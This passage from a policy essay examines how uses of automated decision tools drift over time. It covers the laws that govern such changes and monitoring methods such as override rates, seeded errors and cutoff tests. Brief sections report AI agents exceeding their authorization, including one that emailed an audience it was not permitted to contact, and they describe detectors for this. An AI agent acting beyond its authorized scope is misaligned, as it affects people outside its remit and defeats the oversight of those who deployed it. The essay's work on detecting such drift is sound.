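California's threshold is higher. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), its rules on automated decisions, also effective January 1, 2027, cover only technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A tool falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. For covered tools, California requires a risk assessment, which a business must update within 45 days of a material change. This update requirement is closer to a duty to reassess a new use than anything in Colorado's law.

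### Are influence tests too vague?

Businesses object that they often can't tell whether an output influenced someone. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) warned that Colorado's broad wording could disrupt routine commercial and employment operations, and asked for a higher threshold, like California's.

Colorado's attorney general has tried to make the test more concrete in draft rules from August 2026, which offered two definitions of a minimal factor. Ogletree reports that under the lower threshold, a factor is minimal only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Both versions presumed that a score or ranking about a person influenced the decision if the decision-maker had it in front of them and the outcome agreed with it. Companies could rebut this with evidence. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*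 gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

An interim draft in October adopted the other, less sweeping definition but kept the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A good reviewer and a good tool will often agree even if neither influences the other. If each makes the right yes-or-no decision 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree in 82 percent of cases (both right in 81 percent and both wrong in 1 percent). If the reviewer sees the output in every case, the presumption would apply to all of these agreements. Crenshaw adds that the presumption could discourage companies from having people review outputs at all.

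The arithmetic supports Crenshaw's criticism of treating agreement as proof, but the rule treats agreement only as grounds for a presumption. By Crenshaw's own account, a company can rebut it by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. A recruiter could show this by recording a decision before opening the score, which would also reduce anchoring. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the company because the company, unlike the applicant, has the records.

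Cost is a stronger objection, especially for harmless uses. Crenshaw complains that the interim rules would require companies to name each source of personal data, including sources that only a vendor's suppliers might know. A small employer could spend more on tracing data than on reading the applications. Europe's duties can cost even more. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems to the European Commission. A broad influence test makes more sense when it triggers a short notice first and requires costly testing only for serious decisions.

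### A new purpose for the data

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organization must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. Unless the person consents or a suitable law allows the new use, the organization has to consider:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
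- how sensitive the data is
- the possible consequences for the person
- any safeguards, such as encryption

The organization must also tell people about the new purpose before the new use begins. An employer that used building-entry records to discipline people for lateness would have to justify the change. The context counts against the employer because workers can't easily avoid using the door, and being disciplined is worse than being denied entry for a day.

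The bank's use of its summarizer to rank applicants is less likely to break this rule, because applicants supplied their data for a hiring decision and ranking them serves the same broad purpose. Purpose limitation works well for data that moves between departments or agencies, but it can fail to cover a change in how heavily people rely on an output. An organization can also reduce the chance of a conflict by describing its original purpose broadly, although "improving our services" would usually be too vague.

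People in the EU can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, but they first have to find out about the new use. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

### Outside the range a bank has validated

Bank regulators come closest to treating a change of use as a technical problem. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011. Under the new guidance, when a bank extends a model beyond its original application, "sound practice involves considering additional analysis of the new usage", along with a review of existing controls. According to the guidance, a sound model with accurate outputs can still be very risky if people misuse it.

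Suppose the bank builds a model to estimate total losses on its car loans, then uses it to decide which individuals get loans. Errors that canceled out across thousands of borrowers now lead to individual rejections. Under the guidance, the bank should consider analyzing the new use, and its list of models should help it notice the change. Unlike most of the other rules, the guidance also suggests that banks monitor the conditions under which a model they consider unimportant could become important.

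But the guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It mainly applies to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences", so the harm to a rejected borrower may get less attention than the bank's losses. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, whose use a single instruction can change. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other agencies, says the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

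### Contracts, licenses and model cards

Contracts can fill some of these gaps. A city buying license plate readers could limit their use to finding stolen vehicles, require a council vote before any other use, and reserve the right to inspect search logs. Vendors can also restrict uses, through acceptable-use policies for services they host and licenses for models that people download. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with restrictions like these.

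These restrictions work only if someone can see a breach and has the power to respond. In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and in September the company cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services. Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists. It said it had not looked at the customer's content because of its privacy commitments.

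A developer has even less control over a model that people can download. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama, a Meta model whose license prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorized, but it could not switch off copies on other people's computers. By the end of 2023, tens of thousands of models and software projects had adopted licenses that restrict what users may do with them, but that count doesn't measure how often users comply.

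Model cards are weaker because they inform users without binding them. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, including its intended uses and the uses it is unsuitable for. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that developers often left the sections on limitations and evaluation blank. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models, downloads seemed to rise moderately. Better documentation may help people choose a model, but the study did not measure whether it prevented misuse.

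There is little other evidence that written restrictions change behavior. Police departments that told officers to treat facial recognition matches only as leads still made arrests based on matches alone. A card or policy does at least leave a dated record of the original purpose.

These documents also affect liability under Colorado's law. In a discrimination suit under state law, a developer is liable only to the extent that the customer used its tool in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require developers to describe which types of consequential decision their tool is for and which it is not for. This should make the documents more precise, but a developer could list few uses and quietly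 profit from others. Its advertisements and contracts would then be important evidence.

The law also exempts some chatbots if their acceptable-use policy prohibits using their output in consequential decisions. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies had a narrower ban, on automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review". The exemption also requires that nobody has marketed, configured or intended the chatbot for consequential decisions. An employer whose recruiters routinely ignore the policy might therefore lose the exemption.

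People harmed by a breach usually can't enforce a contract between a vendor and its customer. UnitedHealth promised that clinicians would make decisions, and its members could sue over that promise only because they had their own contract with the insurer.

### One summarizer under each rule

The table applies these rules to the bank's summarizer after recruiters start asking it to rank applicants, assuming the European duties already apply.

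| Rule | Would ranking trigger a duty? | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the bank has changed the tool's intended purpose | Informal uses that nobody writes down |
| SCHUFA ruling | Yes, if recruiters draw strongly on the ranking | Moderate influence on many decisions |
| Colorado's law | Probably, if the ranking affects who gets hired | Whether the ranking is accurate |
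| GDPR purpose limitation | Probably not, because the data is still for hiring | Heavier reliance on the same data |
| Bank model guidance | No, because the tool uses generative AI | Harm to people outside the bank |
| M-25-21 | No, but it could if a federal agency used the tool | Private companies and local police |
| FDA rules | No, because the tool is not a medical device | Doctors' unapproved uses |
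| Vendor's contract | Only if its terms restrict ranking | Breaches the vendor can't see |

Now suppose the bank had approved the ranking from the start to decide which applications to read first. The ranking would already have been high-risk under the EU Act because it profiles applicants. Over the next year, recruiters stop opening applications below the top 50. The stated purpose, data and software are the same, so only the SCHUFA ruling and Colorado's law are likely to treat the change as important. Even they might not require anything new if the bank already treated the ranking as influential. The EU Act would still require the bank to monitor the system, but the bank would have to notice that recruiters had stopped opening the lower-ranked applications.

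American police departments can fall outside all of these rules. When detectives in Florence, Kentucky, treated a face match as grounds for an arrest, no federal memo, medical rule, bank guidance or Colorado statute required them to reassess the software. Alain Vizcay Osorio had to rely on the constitutional ban on unreasonable arrests, which he could invoke only after the police had jailed him. The US military does have a rule of its own, Directive 3000.09, but the directive's provision for new reviews does not cover Maven.

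## How could a change of use be detected?

Many of the legal duties that follow a change of use depend on somebody noticing the change. A change of use is harder to notice than a fault because the software may work exactly as before. Scope drift is a change over time in what people use a system for, who uses it, or what happens to others as a result.

### Why accuracy checks miss it

Suppose a county benefits office buys software that compares the income on each application with tax records and flags mismatches. Each week it flags 200 of 1,000 applications, and 125 of those flags are right. Caseworkers catch 60 of the 75 wrong ones and phone the other 140 applicants to ask about the mismatch. A year later, they suspend payments to the 140 applicants left each week instead of phoning them. The software's inputs and accuracy haven't changed, so a dashboard that tracks only those would look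 the same, even though the 15 people whose wrong flags caseworkers miss each week now lose money.

Statisticians usually look for three other kinds of drift. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) define them in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, written for a working group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs a model receives. In one case, a software update to mammography equipment altered the images, and an unchanged AI system's recall rate tripled. Target drift is a change in P(y), how often the outcome the model predicts occurs, as when a pandemic makes pneumonia more common. Concept drift is a change in P(y | X), the probability of that outcome given the inputs, for example when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis.

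At the benefits office, the change was in P(D | S), the chance of a decision D given the software's output S. The scheme does not include P(D | S), and nothing it does include changed. The closest entry is a change in the model's cutoff, which the office never altered. Rotalinti and colleagues say that people should interpret drift in light of a device's intended purpose, but their categories aren't designed to show that the purpose has changed.

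Checking outputs one by one can also miss a change of use. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that sent emails about investment returns. Every email was well written and gave the correct return and benchmark comparison, but the agent was writing to an audience it was not authorized to contact. A compliance officer reading the emails would have found nothing wrong. The problem was visible only in the sequence of database queries behind them.

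*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, catalogs problems in monitoring but does not set a standard. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Several of the gaps it identifies matter for scope drift. Organizations know little about who their users are, what those users intend or how their behavior changes, and they underuse the data their systems already collect. One participant asked what "the actual uses end up being" after deployment and how they shift from what people expected, which the report lists among the field's open questions.

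### Signals inside an organization

The benefits office could watch for several signs of a new use, though each could have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Possible sign of a new use | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| User groups | Fraud investigators get logins | They are covering for absent caseworkers |
| Connections | The flag feeds into the payment system | The office is replacing an old database |
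| Output fields | "Suggested action" appears beside the flag | The vendor added it and nobody reads it |
| Query content | Staff ask which applicants to deny | Somebody is testing the software |
| Time per review | The typical review falls from six minutes to 40 seconds | The vendor improved the screen |
| Override rate | Caseworkers reject 20 percent of flags, down from 30 | The software makes fewer mistakes |
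| Action after a flag | Suspensions become much more common | Flagged applications have more serious problems |

New users, connections and fields are the easiest changes to detect because they appear in access lists and settings. The office can get an alert the same day without any statistics. Review time is harder to interpret, but it can sometimes show that reviews aren't being done as claimed. Completing 200 reviews takes 20 hours at six minutes each, but just over two hours at 40 seconds each. If the office's policy is that caseworkers phone every applicant before deciding, 40-second reviews are too short to include the calls.

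Software agents need closer monitoring because their use can change in the middle of a task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) lists four ways an agent can exceed its authorization: reading data without permission, using a tool for an unapproved purpose, affecting people or records outside its target, and saving information or scheduling follow-ups when asked to act only once.

Many existing detectors compare an agent's behavior with the task it has been given. This can reveal when an attacker has hijacked the task, but not when an employee has assigned a new one. If a recruiter asks a résumé summarizer to name the five best applicants, ranking becomes the task, so the agent is still doing what it was assigned. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a detector that instead compares actions with a lasting record of the agent's purpose. It can flag an action that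 serves the user's request but exceeds what the organization deployed the agent to do. The method is still at the research stage, and it works only if somebody has written down the agent's purpose.

### How often action follows a flag

A simple measure of how closely decisions track an output is

P(action | flag) − P(action | no flag).

Suppose the benefits office used to suspend payment in 10 percent of flagged cases and 4 percent of the others, a gap of 6 percentage points. Once caseworkers suspend payment whenever they agree with a flag, the rate for flagged cases rises to 70 percent and the gap to 66 points. The office can calculate this gap only if it also keeps records of unflagged cases.

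A large gap doesn't prove that the flag caused the action, because a careful person might have picked out the same cases without it. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides unusually good evidence on this point because a judge there saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation, either cash bail or release on a signature, in only a randomly chosen subset of hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the counts for both sets of hearings but not the gap, which can be calculated from them.

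| | Cash bail when the tool recommended it | Cash bail when it did not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 149 of 344 (43%) | 89 of 599 (15%) | 28 points |
| Recommendation shown | 173 of 335 (52%) | 70 of 613 (11%) | 40 points |

The gap was 28 points even when the judge couldn't see the recommendation, presumably because the judge and the tool were responding to some of the same facts. Showing the recommendation added about 12 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 3 to 20), bringing the gap to about 40. An auditor who saw only the 40-point gap and attributed all of it to the tool would have overstated the tool's influence more than threefold. A sudden change in the gap is better evidence of influence than its size, and hiding some outputs at random provides better evidence than either.

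### Why a fall in overrides is ambiguous

Caseworkers at the benefits office normally override 30 percent of the 200 weekly flags, or about 60. One week they override only 40. If each flag has the same independent chance of an override, the standard deviation is

√(200 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 6.5,

so 40 is about 3.1 standard deviations below the expected number. A fall that large would happen by chance in only about one week in 1,000. Still, a county that watched 20 tools every week would expect about one such false alarm a year. Real overrides also tend to vary more than the formula assumes, because caseworkers differ and similar applications arrive together. If the actual standard deviation is 10, then 40 is only two standard deviations low. The office should therefore measure its normal variation before setting an alarm.

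Even a real fall doesn't show that caseworkers have stopped checking. Both of these explanations produce exactly 40 overrides:

| | Wrong flags | Wrong flags caught | Wrong flags missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| The software improved | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Caseworkers check less | 75 | 40 | 35 |

The override rate can't show whether the software has improved or caseworkers are checking less, perhaps because of automation bias. Five fewer people a week suffer from an uncaught mistake in the first case, and 20 more do in the second.

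A high override rate is not necessarily good either. In a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) report that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. An office that rewarded overrides could easily get more of them without improving its decisions.

A slow decline is harder to detect than a sudden one. If overrides fall by one a week, they go from 60 to 40 in 20 weeks. But if the office compares each week with the average of the previous four, the difference is only 2.5 overrides, or 0.4 standard deviations, which is too small to trigger an alarm. This pattern fits Koops's definition of function creep, in which each step looks like more of the same. The office would detect the decline if it compared every week with a fixed figure from the day it approved the tool.

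### Seeded errors and withheld outputs

The office could test whether caseworkers still catch mistakes by attaching wrong flags to 40 closed cases with known answers and mixing them into the queue over several weeks. Caseworkers who still catch 80 percent of errors would catch about 32, while those whose catch rate had fallen to 53 percent, as in the table, would catch about 21. Ten seeded errors would be too few, because caseworkers with the lower catch rate would still catch seven or more about a quarter of the time.

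Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images. Researchers have also planted wrong AI suggestions in experiments with doctors. An office that uses this method has to make sure that no planted flag affects a real applicant's payment. The planted errors also need to be realistic, since staff who catch an absurd one may still miss a plausible one.

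*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied an accidental version of this test, in which a technical glitch had shown child welfare call workers wrong risk scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging, but many of the errors were mild, and reviewers elsewhere may have less information besides the score.

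The office could also withhold outputs, as the Dane County researchers did. It would give caseworkers a random mix of flagged and unflagged applications without showing which were which. Suppose caseworkers used to find a problem in 60 percent of the applications with hidden flags. If that rises to 70 percent, the software has probably improved, or the cases have become clearer. If it stays at 60 percent while agreement with visible flags rises, the visible flags are probably having more influence. Reliably distinguishing 60 from 70 percent takes about 360 hidden flags in each period, or 18 weeks at 20 a week, so seeded errors can give a faster answer.

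Withholding flags can mislead when people have already adapted to a tool. After a year of seeing flags, a caseworker may have learned that the software often flags seasonal workers, and may suspect them even when no flag is visible. Decisions with and without flags would then look similar, and the software would wrongly appear to have little influence. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of decision aids had dealt with this kind of adaptation.

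Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of a tool into parts. The immediate effect is the difference between seeing its output for the first time and never having seen it. The habituation effect is the difference between having seen it all along and seeing it for the first time. The two add up to the full effect of using the tool rather than working without it. If a flag raises suspensions by 5 points in a caseworker's first week and by 30 points after a year, habituation accounts for 25 of the 30. They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have lost access to a tool with people who never had it.

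They propose measuring all of these by giving some staff the tool throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest start or stop using it on staggered dates. So far they have compared this design with the usual ones mathematically and in simulations. In the Dane County trial, researchers looked for carryover from one case to the next and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

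Lee and colleagues swapped outputs instead of hiding them. A selective American university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 that estimated each applicant's chance of admission. The researchers built two models that gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants, then randomly chose which score officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The models were about equally accurate, so the researchers did not knowingly give anyone a worse one. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher of their two scores.

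The university had told officers to use the score as a rough guide, not a cutoff, and the result suggests they did. A monitoring test can therefore provide evidence that people are still using a tool as approved. But every application had a score, so the experiment can't show whether officers would have decided differently without scores.

### The cutoff test

If people use a score only as information, the chance that they act should usually change gradually as the score rises. A sudden jump at one value suggests that they are treating that value as a cutoff. Suppose the benefits software also rates each mismatch from 0 to 100, and the office has not approved any cutoff. If caseworkers suspend payment for 12 percent of applicants who score 69 and 81 percent of those who score 70, somebody has probably introduced a cutoff at 70.

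Researchers used this method to study Wisconsin's dropout warnings, but the outcome they measured was graduation, whereas here it is the decision. If the rate of a decision jumps from 0 to 100 percent at the cutoff, the score alone determines the decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a "fuzzy" version for cases where crossing the cutoff changes the probability of a decision but doesn't determine it. It adds that researchers may need to make special arrangements to collect past scores, because organizations don't always keep them.

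Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, applied a version of the test to real bail decisions in Kentucky. The state's tool scored defendants from 0 to 24 and labeled them low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new policy began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants who scored below 14. The tool's use shifted from describing risk to recommending a decision, while the scoring method stayed the same.

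After the policy began, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. But the gap was already 6.5 points before the policy. Judges could already see the label change from "moderate" to "high" at that score, and defendants just above it were more likely to have a past felony conviction. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves an estimated effect of 6.2 points for the recommendation, about half the estimate from the later data alone.

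Even 6.2 points is substantial, since only 16 percent of defendants at the cutoff avoided money bail. Some judges may have ignored the risk labels before the policy required judges to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for borderline cases. Albright attributes the increase to judges being able to share the blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation.

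A tool's use may have changed even if there is no visible jump in the data. Each caseworker might have a different cutoff, which would blur the jump in the office's combined data. When recruiters read only the 50 highest-ranked applications, the score of the fiftieth changes with every job, so an auditor would have to look for a jump at rank 50 instead of at a particular score.

### Detection from outside

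People outside an organization rarely have its logs, but they can compare what it has said or bought at different times. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, though these leave out much military and intelligence work. If an entry read "summarizes claims for staff" one year and "identifies claims for denial" the next, that would be a strong reason to investigate, but not proof of a change, because the agency might have reworded the entry to describe an old use more accurately. An agency could also keep the old wording after its practice had changed.

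Procurement records can show changes that an inventory leaves out. A contract renewal might add an analytics module, more user licenses or a connection to another agency's database. The minutes of the meeting that approved the original purchase would show whether officials discussed the addition. But procurement records would miss a change that requires no purchase, such as staff starting to act on outputs they used to only read.

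Court files are better for finding out what people did with an output, because a judge can order an organization to produce documents it would not publish, as happened in the UnitedHealth case. But lawsuits are slow, and someone has to be harmed and learn about the tool before they can sue. Journalists can start sooner, as the Associated Press did with the Border Patrol's hidden cameras.

Incident databases, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's monitor and the AI Incident Database, collect reports of harm from many places. Rao and colleagues report that each database uses its own criteria and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A rise in entries could therefore mean more harm or just more reporting. The databases are also poorly suited to detecting function creep that has not yet caused a visible injury, or that does a little harm to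 thousands of people. They are more useful for checking whether a problem in one city has already appeared in another.

### Usage analysis and field trials

Companies that provide AI models can see patterns across many customers. Anthropic's Clio tool analyzes how people use its models and reports the results in aggregate to protect privacy. A provider might notice that an employer's requests have shifted from summarizing résumés to choosing between applicants. But Rao and colleagues note that Clio can't definitively establish what a user intends, and a provider usually doesn't know whether the employer acted on the answer. The employer knows its hiring decisions but may not have looked at the requests, so neither the provider nor the employer can calculate the action gap alone. If customers run a model on their own computers, there may be no provider that can see their requests.

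Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that ordinary records of logins and software requests rarely show how a tool fits into somebody's work. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) plans to have large panels of people use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks. The system would log whether participants followed or overrode recommendations, and participants would report how they had adapted, repurposed or abandoned the tool. Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same tasks for comparison. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into measures that organizations could compare.

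FRAME is still being built, so its value is unproven. It could reveal likely new uses before an organization buys a tool. If many participants used a summarizer to rank things, for example, an employer could prepare for that. But its panels would work on substitute tasks designed to avoid risk to participants, without a caseworker's deadlines or a manager's targets, so the results couldn't establish what a particular office was doing.

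*CIRCLE* (2026), another evaluation proposal, includes continuous monitoring of a system in actual use. In its example, a school would track how teachers and students use a chatbot as lessons and classrooms change. This is closer to what is needed to detect function creep in a particular place, but it requires more work from each school.

### A workable procedure

An organization could combine these methods in a short procedure, starting with a dated record of the approved use. The benefits office might record that the software flags income mismatches for caseworkers, that a caseworker must speak to the applicant before changing any payment, and that nobody may use the flags for fraud investigations. The record should also include the normal override rate, review time and action gap, because nobody can reconstruct these later without good logs. Medical device labels and model cards are established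 ways to record an intended use, but recording how people normally respond to the outputs would be less familiar.

The office would then list events that require a review, such as a new user group, a connection to another system, a new output field or a more serious consequence for applicants. For the override rate, it could use the warning and action thresholds that Rotalinti and colleagues describe for medical AI. With 200 flags a week and a standard deviation of 6.5 overrides, someone would look at the data if there were 47 or fewer overrides in a week, and the office would hold a formal review with seeded errors if there were 40 or fewer. Regulators already accept agreed plans for updating medical software, but those plans cover changes by the manufacturer. Using such plans for changes by users is a proposal, and Rao and colleagues list as an open question what should trigger a new evaluation.

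One named person should have the authority to stop the use. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" This person shouldn't be a manager whose targets depend on the tool, as naviHealth's targets for length of stay depended on its predictions. The office also needs a way to work without the software. The person in charge may be reluctant to turn it off if caseworkers have forgotten how to check income themselves, the kind of loss the skilling effect would measure.

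Approval should expire unless somebody renews it with current evidence. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes time-limited certificates tied to a specific use. A system that no longer complied would automatically lose its legal permission to operate. A sudden shutdown could do harm in a hospital or a benefits office, so it might be safer to return the system to its original use, for example by disconnecting its flags from the payment system while leaving them visible to caseworkers.

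A written expiry date may not be enough, since some of the Border Patrol's temporary plate readers became permanent. If the software itself disconnects on that date, someone has to decide to keep using it.

Organizations and researchers have tried several of these parts separately, mostly to evaluate decisions rather than to catch function creep. Combining them is a proposal, and its costs are uncertain. A county might reasonably require the seeded errors for a tool that can stop someone's income but not for one that sorts maintenance requests.

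### What can still go undetected

Missing records are the most basic problem. An office may delete old scores or keep no record of cases the software didn't flag. When several systems handle a case, their logs may be in different places and hard to connect. Employees can also paste an application into a chatbot on a personal account, which leaves the office with no record. Secrecy also hides the use of a system from outsiders, such as defendants who never learn that police ran a face search.

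More complete logs create privacy risks. A record of what caseworkers ask a chatbot may contain applicants' medical or financial details. Managers can also use a record of every review to discipline slow workers, which would be function creep in the monitoring system itself. The office can reduce these risks by keeping weekly totals where possible, limiting who can see individual records and deleting those records on a schedule. But the cutoff test and the action gap both require linking scores to decisions case by case, so some risk is unavoidable.

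Staff can also learn to game these measures. If managers expect a 30 percent override rate, caseworkers can reject a few low-stakes flags each week to reach it. If managers track review time, caseworkers can leave a case open on the screen while they do something else. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this concern as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it. Tests with seeded errors are harder to game, as long as staff can't recognize the errors.

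Even if they are honest and keep good records, small organizations collect evidence slowly because they have few cases. An office with ten flags a week would need 20 weeks to collect as much evidence as the county gets in one. A police department that runs a few face searches a month would need years to detect a change from override statistics, so a supervisor would do better to read every case file and check what evidence the detective had besides the match.
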